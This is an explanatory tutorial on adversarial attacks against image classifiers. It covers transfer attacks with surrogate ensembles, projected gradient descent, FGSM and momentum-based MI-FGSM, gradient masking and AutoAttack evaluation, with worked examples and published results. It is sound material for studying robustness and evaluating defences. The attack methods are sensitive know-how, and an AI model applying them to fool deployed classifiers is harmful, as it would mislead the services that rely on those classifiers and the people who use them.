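# Projected gradient descent for adversarial examples, with momentum and model ensembles in transfer attacks

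## What a transfer attack is and what it tries to optimise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes its pixel values by amounts a person hardly notices, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. The quickest way to find such a change uses the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. Owners of deployed models seldom share these gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds the change using other models whose gradients are available, then tries the altered photograph on the target model.

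Christian Szegedy and co-authors first studied the transfer of adversarial examples between networks in 2013, using networks that read handwritten digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended this work to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service. They knew nothing about Clarifai's model or training data. They used four public networks to alter 100 photographs, then submitted them to the service. They judged that 76 received labels unrelated to the picture.

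### The vocabulary, on one photograph

Liu and colleagues drew several of their diagrams for an ImageNet photograph of an anemone fish, which serves as the running example here. The photograph has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, so it is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network classifier computes one raw score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The network predicts the label with the highest probability.

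The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Cross-entropy, the common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the correct label is "anemone fish", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph to raise it.

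The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the image can change. Most work in this field uses the l-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value. The l-infinity ball around the fish image is the set of all images in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred methods, uses the customary ε = 16/255. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, this lets all 150,528 values change at once, each by up to 16 in either direction, or about 6% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128, for example, can end anywhere between 112 and 144.

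The other common measure is the l-2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. If every one of N values moves by ε, the l-2 length is ε√N. For the fish at 16/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that comes to 24.3. Turning one value from black to full brightness has an l-2 length of only 1, well within an l-2 limit of 24.3, but it is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit. A budget therefore has to be stated together with its norm.

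A white-box attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access, though some can query the model and see its scores or labels. A pure transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker uses the gradients of surrogate models to make the perturbation, then tests it on the target model.

An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues made perturbations on one ImageNet network at a time, using 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples fooled a second network, but at most 4% of the targeted ones produced the chosen label there. A targeted image has to land in the region for one particular label out of 999 others,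 while an untargeted image only has to leave the region that the target network labels "anemone fish".

The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool a given model, and papers count it in at least three ways. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used only photographs that every model in the study classified correctly. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified adversarial example, even if the target already misclassified the original photograph. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the rate only among examples that fooled the surrogate. One of Dong and colleagues' attacks fooled its surrogate 72.3% of the time and a second network 28.2% of the time. Under the survey's definition, the second figure could be as high as 39%.

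### The objective one wants and the objective one has

Suppose the attacker could list every model that the altered fish might meet, with the probability of each. The natural aim would be to make the expected loss over that list as high as possible. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, write this as the population risk of an altered image x′ with true label y:

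$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(\theta; x'), y)\,]$$

Here θ stands for a model's parameters, P for the distribution from which models come, and ℓ for the loss. The most transferable adversarial example, x\*, is the image inside the ball with the highest L_P. Nobody can compute it, because the list is not available. The attacker has T surrogates and can compute their average, the empirical risk:

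$$L_E(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f(\theta_t; x'), y)$$

Projected gradient descent or a variant then increases L_E in small steps, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Call the image it finds x̂. By optimising L_E instead of L_P, the attacker loses L_P(x\*) − L_P(x̂), which Yao and colleagues call the transferability error. They prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E at any input. L_P(x\*) exceeds L_E(x\*) by at most one such gap. L_E(x\*) cannot exceed L_E(x̂), because x̂ maximises L_E. L_E(x̂) in turn exceeds L_P(x̂) by at most one more gap.

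The middle step assumes that the search finds the maximum of L_E. If it falls short, the shortfall is added to the bound. A transfer attack can therefore fail because the optimiser did poorly on the surrogates or because the surrogates represent the other models poorly. Adding surrogates helps only with the second problem.

The distribution P deserves some suspicion. Yao and colleagues treat the training of the surrogates as a random draw from it, whereas in practice attackers download whatever networks are public. An average over one family of architectures estimates the risk for that family. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ten steps and momentum, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time. They fooled ViT, a vision transformer, 14.5% of the time. (Both figures include photographs that the target already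 misclassified.)

Average loss is also only a proxy for success. An adversarial example with losses of 10 and 0.05 on two models has an average loss of about 5, but the second model still gives the correct label 95% probability. An example with a loss of 2.5 on each model has half the average loss but probably fools both.

### The perturbation as something one trains

In the closing discussion of their paper, Dong and colleagues compare finding an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and transfer corresponds to generalisation, meaning performance on cases not used in training. This analogy has shaped much of the work since.

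| Training a classifier | Making a transferable perturbation |
|---|---|
| Weights | Changes to the pixel values |
| Training examples | Surrogate models |
| Average loss over the training examples (lowered) | Average loss over the surrogates (raised) |
| Accuracy on unseen examples | Success on target models |
| Overfitting | Fooling the surrogates and little else |

Their own measurements fit the comparison with overfitting well. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255, a single large step along the sign of the gradient fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, 72.3% of the time and an unseen network, Inception-v4, 28.2% of the time. Ten smaller steps raised the first rate to 100% and lowered the second to 22.8%, as expected if the attack overfits to the surrogate as a model would to a single training example. Using more surrogates, which corresponds to adding training data, improved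 transfer, also as expected. With Inception-v3 now as the target, ten-step attacks on each of three other networks fooled it 26.7%, 35.8% and 37.8% of the time, and an attack on all three together fooled it 72.1% of the time.

Dong and colleagues predicted from the analogy that whatever helps a trained model generalise should also help a perturbation transfer. They were thinking of momentum and larger training sets. Many of the methods in the 2026 benchmark do come from model training, including better optimisers and random transformations of the input.

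The analogy is weaker on the data side. Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). But surrogates are few and often closely related. Dong and colleagues used eight in the entry that won the untargeted attack competition at NIPS 2017.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that using more surrogates made no visible difference to transfer. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed and made perturbations on one, three, five or seven of them. But success on the unseen networks was already equal to success on the attacked ones, or slightly below it, so there was little difference for extra surrogates to reduce. The perturbation budgets were also very large, starting at 0.25, compared with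 0.063 for a budget of 16/255. The experiment provides little evidence about surrogates that differ in architecture.

### Why a perturbation transfers at all

An average over surrogates is informative about the target because different models' mistakes are not independent. The most direct evidence comes from their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a model's label changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, an image had to move an average l-2 distance of 1.64 in an adversarial direction to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary lay only 0.32 away from the first. The perturbations had length 5, long enough to cross both. Liu and colleagues moved the anemone fish image along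 the gradient of VGG-16 and plotted where five ImageNet networks changed their label. These boundaries also lined up closely, and the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange".

The cosine of the angle between the gradients of any two of the networks was close to 0. This seems hard to reconcile with *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which traces transfer to three quantities: the size of the target's gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies from one training run to another. Alignment matters because, to a first-order approximation, a step of l-2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by ε times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

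The conflict may be smaller than it seems. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.003, so two gradients with a cosine of 0.03 could be called "nearly orthogonal" and still be ten times more aligned than random directions. Liu and colleagues also found that random noise transfers far worse than gradient-based perturbations, which suggests that the gradients do have something in common.

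In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that separately trained models have similar boundaries because they are likely to learn the same patterns from the training data, including ones that predict the label well but that a tiny change can flip. They perturbed small photographs so that a standard network assigned them to a wrong class, relabelled each photograph with that class, and trained new networks on the result. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on them still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. When the training set was made with a ResNet-50, the architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 fooled most often.

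Recent explanations focus on how networks represent concepts internally. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts therefore overlap, and a change along one affects others. Models trained on similar data have similar overlaps. In small synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the overlaps became more alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this overlap might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed explanation.

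These accounts are compatible, and in all of them transfer depends on what the two models have in common. Transfer can fail, as it did between linear and quadratic models on a variant of the digits data that Tramèr and colleagues built. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer depends on the pair of models and is strongly associated with shared pretraining.

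### Three averages that share a name

Papers on transfer average gradients over several kinds of thing, and "ensemble size" can refer to any of them. One formula holds all three. For n images, T models and m altered copies of each image, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n\,T\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_t(\tau_j(x_i+\delta)),\, y_i\big)$$

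where each τ_j is a small alteration, such as a resize, a shift or a little added noise.

- **Copies of one image (m).** The attacker feeds one surrogate many versions of the perturbed fish, either transformed or sampled from nearby points, and averages the gradients. Gu and colleagues describe random transformations as a guard against overfitting to the surrogate. Some methods go further and treat the network together with a transformation as if it were an additional model. The hope is success on unseen models, at no cost in extra surrogates.

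- **Models (T).** This is the average in L_E, and the model ensemble proper. The hope is again success on unseen models.

- **Images (n).** A single perturbation has to work on many photographs, the fish among them. *Universal perturbation* is the name for one meant to fool a model on most images. The 2019 paper *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) speaks here of an "ensemble of examples", which is easy to confuse with an ensemble of models. What the attacker hopes for is success on unseen photographs, and success on unseen models is a separate matter.

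Gupta and colleagues used 20 images and up to seven networks in their experiment, so a reader could report its ensemble size as 20, 7 or 140. The number of gradient computations multiplies in the same way. Using 20 copies of the fish on four surrogates takes 80 gradient computations per step, or 800 over ten steps.

Each average also limits the loss that the attacker can reach, because a perturbation that has to serve several models or images at once can do no better on average than perturbations made for each separately. In Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks, averaging over models lowered success on the models used but raised it on unseen ones. Perturbations made on one network produced the chosen label on that network every time and on others at most 4% of the time. Those made on four networks together produced it on those four between 63% and 99% of the time, and on a fifth, unseen network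 between 11% and 46% of the time. The four-network perturbations were about a third larger, but enlarging the single-network ones had not made their labels transfer.

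## Running projected gradient descent on one model

Averaging over several surrogates requires a way to raise the loss on one, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD follows the gradient in small steps and returns to the l-infinity ball whenever a step leaves it. It is called "descent" because optimisation methods conventionally minimise, and raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

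### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image x, with one entry g_i for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an l-infinity limit, each δ_i can take any value from −ε to ε, independently of the others. The term g_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and magnitude ε. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the |g_i|. A pixel value with a tiny gradient changes by as much as one with a large gradient.

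An l-2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the perturbation should change pixels more where the gradient is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ is at most ε‖g‖₂. The perturbation δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient rescaled to length ε, reaches this maximum.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the sign step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes the l-2 version.

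Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. Suppose all 150,528 entries of the anemone fish's gradient had the same size m. At a budget of 16/255, a perturbation whose signs match the gradient's raises the linearised loss by about 9,400m. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and the loss typically rises or falls by about 24m. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM at a budget of 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images.

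### One family of attacks

FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. PGD does the same from a random starting point.

| Method | Starting point | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The original image | One | ε |
| I-FGSM | The original image | Several | Usually below ε |
| PGD | A random point in the ball | Several | Usually below ε |

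Both iterative methods use the same update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_k))\big)$$

The projection Π replaces a point with the nearest allowed one. For the l-infinity ball it works on each pixel value separately, and it can include the clip to valid pixels, which here run from 0 to 1:

$$\Pi(z)_i = \min\big(\max(z_i,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; 0),\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; 1\big)$$

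On the 0 to 255 scale with a budget of 16, a pixel of 250 in the fish image can fall to 234 but rise only to 255. For an l-2 ball, the attacker scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε, then clips the pixels to the valid range. Clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, so the image stays inside the ball.

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. It predicts the positive class when its score, 2x₁ − x₂, is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3) belongs to the positive class and scores 0.7. The budget is 0.3, so the first value may range from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from 0 to 0.6. The attack starts from the original input and uses a step size of 0.2.

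To raise the loss, the attack has to lower the score, so the sign step is (−0.2, +0.2). The input moves to (0.3, 0.5), where the score is 0.1 and the prediction is still correct. The next step leads to (0.1, 0.7), which is outside the ball in both coordinates. Projection returns it to (0.2, 0.6), where the score is −0.2 and the classifier misclassifies the input. Further steps change nothing, because the input is at the corner of the ball where the loss is highest.

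A single FGSM step of 0.3 reaches the same point as projected gradient descent, because the classifier is linear and the sign of the gradient is therefore the same everywhere. Taking more steps helps only when that sign changes along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which goes against the idea that networks are close to linear around an image. This non-linearity matters less at small budgets, where FGSM often finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, according to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD the field's standard attack.

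### Choosing the settings

Steps that are too small leave part of the budget ε unused. Ten steps of 0.01 cannot move a value by more than 0.1, however large ε is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, found that PGD was weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.01 and overtook it only with steps of 0.05 or more. For such data, it recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. With steps of that size, a pixel value that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the ball only if it never reverses direction. From a random start, it may have to travel up to 2ε to reach the correct edge.

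Steps can also be too large. With a step of 2ε, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient jumps to one of its limits, so the attack can't settle on values in between. Most published settings lie between these extremes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with seven steps for training and 20 for their hardest test.

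Researchers usually measure an attack by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Extra steps strengthened the attack on the model that supplied the gradients, but Dong and colleagues found that they can make attacks less successful on other models.

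With random starts, the attacker can run the search several times on an image and count it as fooled if any run succeeds. On the same paper's robust MNIST network, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and one run of 100 steps reduced it to 91.8%. Twenty runs of 40 steps reduced it to 90.4%, but took eight times as many steps as the 100-step run. In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues used one start per image because each image gets a new start in each later pass.

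The loss can also fall from one step to the next, so the attacker should keep the best image found along the way. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, pointed out that many implementations return the last image instead.

### The conjecture that PGD is as good as gradients allow

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

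$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(\theta; x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network's weights θ on the perturbed inputs it produces. If the inner search misses the worst perturbation, the network looks safer than it is. A network's loss has many local maxima, and gradient ascent could in principle end at a poor one.

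"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al.) reports running PGD on example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100,000 random starting points for each image, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. But the runs had reached different maxima, with perturbations about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations and at angles close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball seemed to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

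They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought finding them would be hard for gradient methods.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that projected gradient ascent comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. Their proof covers a two-layer network with random, untrained weights and a small l-2 budget. It also requires the network's width to grow as the input dimension to the power 5/2, which is about 17 million hidden units for a 784-pixel digit, ignoring constants. They did not show how a local maximum compares with the global maximum in the ball.

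The clustering shows that PGD gives consistent results, but it is weaker evidence that PGD succeeds, because a search that fails for the same reason from every starting point would also give consistent results.

### How PGD came to overstate robustness

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, which are no use for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. Some defences contained operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

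The three researchers used smooth approximations to compute gradients for operations that were hard to differentiate, averaged gradients over many random draws, and changed variables to avoid differentiating through deep computations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences outside those seven, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack.

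Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masked gradients. FGSM may beat PGD, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD misses. A black-box attack may also beat a white-box one, which makes transfer useful as a check. Another sign is a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget or never reaches 100%, since a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

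Gradient masking can occur without any unusual component. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained it for at most one pass at a very low learning rate. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percent, but an attack designed around the front end succeeded almost every time.

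PGD can also fail when a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then close to zero and floating-point arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Small gradients are not a problem, since PGD uses only their sign, but the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't change. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 can cause this failure without changing any prediction.

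Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that ignores such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With z_y the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 10, 8 and 5, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy from 0.13 to about 10⁻⁸⁷.

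### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The other weakness Croce and Hein identified was the fixed step size. The best value varied from model to model, and for any fixed value the loss soon stopped rising, so a large step count was weak evidence of a strong attack. In their replacement, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball, and halves it when progress slows. On the two-input classifier above, its first step reaches the best corner.

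With 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After each cut, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. This schedule explores the ball with long steps first, then refines the result with shorter ones.

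Auto-PGD also has a momentum term. It first computes an ordinary projected step, which leads to a point z, and then mixes that move with the previous one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

This momentum reuses the last change to the image and steadies the large early steps. The momentum in transfer attacks accumulates gradients instead.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the models, but it lowered average robust accuracy only slightly, to 54.0% from 54.8% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss had a larger effect than changing the step size, lowering the average to 48.5%.

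AutoAttack combines four attacks because no single one was reliable on every model. It runs Auto-PGD first on the cross-entropy, then on a targeted version of the DLR loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, is a white-box method that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it also targets nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. The model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

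For 48 of 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and one MNIST defence from 64.3% to 0%.

The networks of Mądry and colleagues held up much better. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0% for their CIFAR-10 model, and from 89.6% to 88.5% for their MNIST model. The conjecture has held fairly well for networks trained against PGD, but it is a poor general rule for judging defences. Even on their MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.6%. The conjecture does not cover Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but the attack's success means that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial perturbations inside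 the ball.

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) challenges the conjecture more directly. The Frank-Wolfe method uses the same gradients as PGD, but moves part of the way towards the allowed point that would maximise the linearised loss, so it never needs a projection. It lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three model types and both datasets in the study. How strongly this counts against the conjecture depends on whether PGD ran with its best settings.

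### Practice in 2025 and 2026

PGD is still the basic white-box attack, and its settings have changed little. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluated models with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, defaults to 100 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. It checks models for masked gradients before the attack.

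AutoAttack is the usual standard for reporting robustness. It underlies RobustBench, the public leaderboard that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses for its comparisons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The choice between PGD and AutoAttack changes the result a good deal. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same training method scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

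Some researchers trim AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut its steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB. These changes raised accuracies by about 0.5% compared with the leaderboard, which hardly matters if every model in a comparison is tested the same way. Full AutoAttack can be too strong to distinguish between models without robust training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all such models fell below 10% accuracy, so the study used a simpler protocol for them.

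An unusual defence can withstand AutoAttack and still fail against an attack adapted to it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that randomly transforms its input and combines predictions from several of its layers. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 61.8%, and plain PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. They then made perturbations on a copy that simply averaged its layers' predictions, averaged gradients over up to 100 random draws, took more steps and changed the loss. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

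Zhang and colleagues made a projection error in their first attempt. Each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations grew to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two authors, found the error. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and used a separate script to evaluate them against the original defence and data.

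## Adding momentum so that the perturbation transfers

Extra steps make I-FGSM stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255 and tested the perturbed photographs on Inception-v3. The attack fooled Inception-v3 37.1% of the time with two steps, but 15.5% with 20. Stopping early is a poor remedy, because a single step often fails even on the surrogate. With momentum, a ten-step attack transfers better than a single-step one.

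### The update, line by line

Dong and colleagues called their attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. It keeps a running total v of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps along the sign of this total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu\,v_k + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v_{k+1})$$

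The fraction is the current gradient divided by its l-1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Gradients change greatly in size during an attack, so without this division the late ones could outweigh the early ones in the running total. With cross-entropy, for example, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 0.01 when the surrogate gives that class a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because it discards the size of each gradient. Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would also work.

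The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so with a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6. The steps cannot add up to more than the budget, so the attacker only has to clip pixels to their valid range.

The decay factor μ sets how much weight old gradients keep in the running total. At 0, the total is just the latest gradient, and the attack is I-FGSM. At 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has an eighth of the weight of the current one. At 1.0, nothing decays, so the total is the sum of all normalised gradients so far, and its sign is the sign of their average. Above 1.0, old gradients count for more than new ones. With μ = 2.0 and ten steps, the first gradient ends up with a weight of 512 and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so the attack comes close to FGSM carried out in small steps.

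A two-pixel image shows the effect. The budget is 16, the attack takes four steps of 4, and the decay is 1.0. The last two columns give the total change to each pixel so far.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running total | Change without momentum | Change with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.4) | (1.0, 0.2) | (8, 0) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.7) | (12, 4) | (12, 12) |
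| 4 | (0.6, −0.4) | (2.1, 0.3) | (16, 0) | (16, 16) |

The first pixel's gradient is always positive, so momentum makes no difference to it. The second pixel's gradient changes sign at every step. I-FGSM moves that pixel up and down and leaves it where it began. Its gradients sum to 0.3, however, so on balance they favour an increase, and MI-FGSM raises the pixel at every step to the edge of the budget. A decay of 0.5 would not have been enough: the running total for the second pixel would have been 0.6, −0.1, 0.45 and −0.175, and the pixel would again have ended at 0. (The example gives both attacks the same gradients. In a real attack the gradients would differ from the third step on, because the two images are no longer the same.)

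### The experiments of 2017

Dong and colleagues tested momentum on the same photographs and at the same budget as FGSM and I-FGSM, with ten steps and a decay of 1.0. These are the success rates of perturbations made on Inception-v3:

| Network under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
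| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

They repeated the experiment with three other surrogates, which gave 24 pairs of a surrogate and an unseen network. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate on all 24. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on all but two, the attacks on Inception-v3 from the closely related Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the extra steps helped slightly. Against adversarially trained networks, momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rates, but they stayed at or below 26.1%.

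Next they varied the decay factor from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The success rate on each unseen network rose to a single peak near 1.0 and then fell. The plain average of all gradients (a factor of 1.0) therefore worked better than the latest gradient alone (0) or a total dominated by the first gradient (2.0).

When they increased the number of steps from one to ten, success on unseen networks gradually declined for I-FGSM and stayed high for MI-FGSM. Ten steps is a short range, though, and MI-FGSM also deteriorated in the longer runs of Tao, Dai and colleagues. When they varied the budget, success on ResNet-152 rose roughly in proportion to it for all three attacks, and fastest with momentum. Momentum therefore lets an attacker reach a given success rate with a smaller change to the photograph.

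### Steadier directions or a longer perturbation

Dong and colleagues offered two explanations, the first of which is that momentum steadies the attack's direction. Models have similar decision boundaries, but each also has unusual regions near an image where it errs and other models don't. An attack that follows the latest gradient can get stuck in such a region, while one with a steadier direction can pass through it. As evidence, they found that the cosine similarity between successive updates was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

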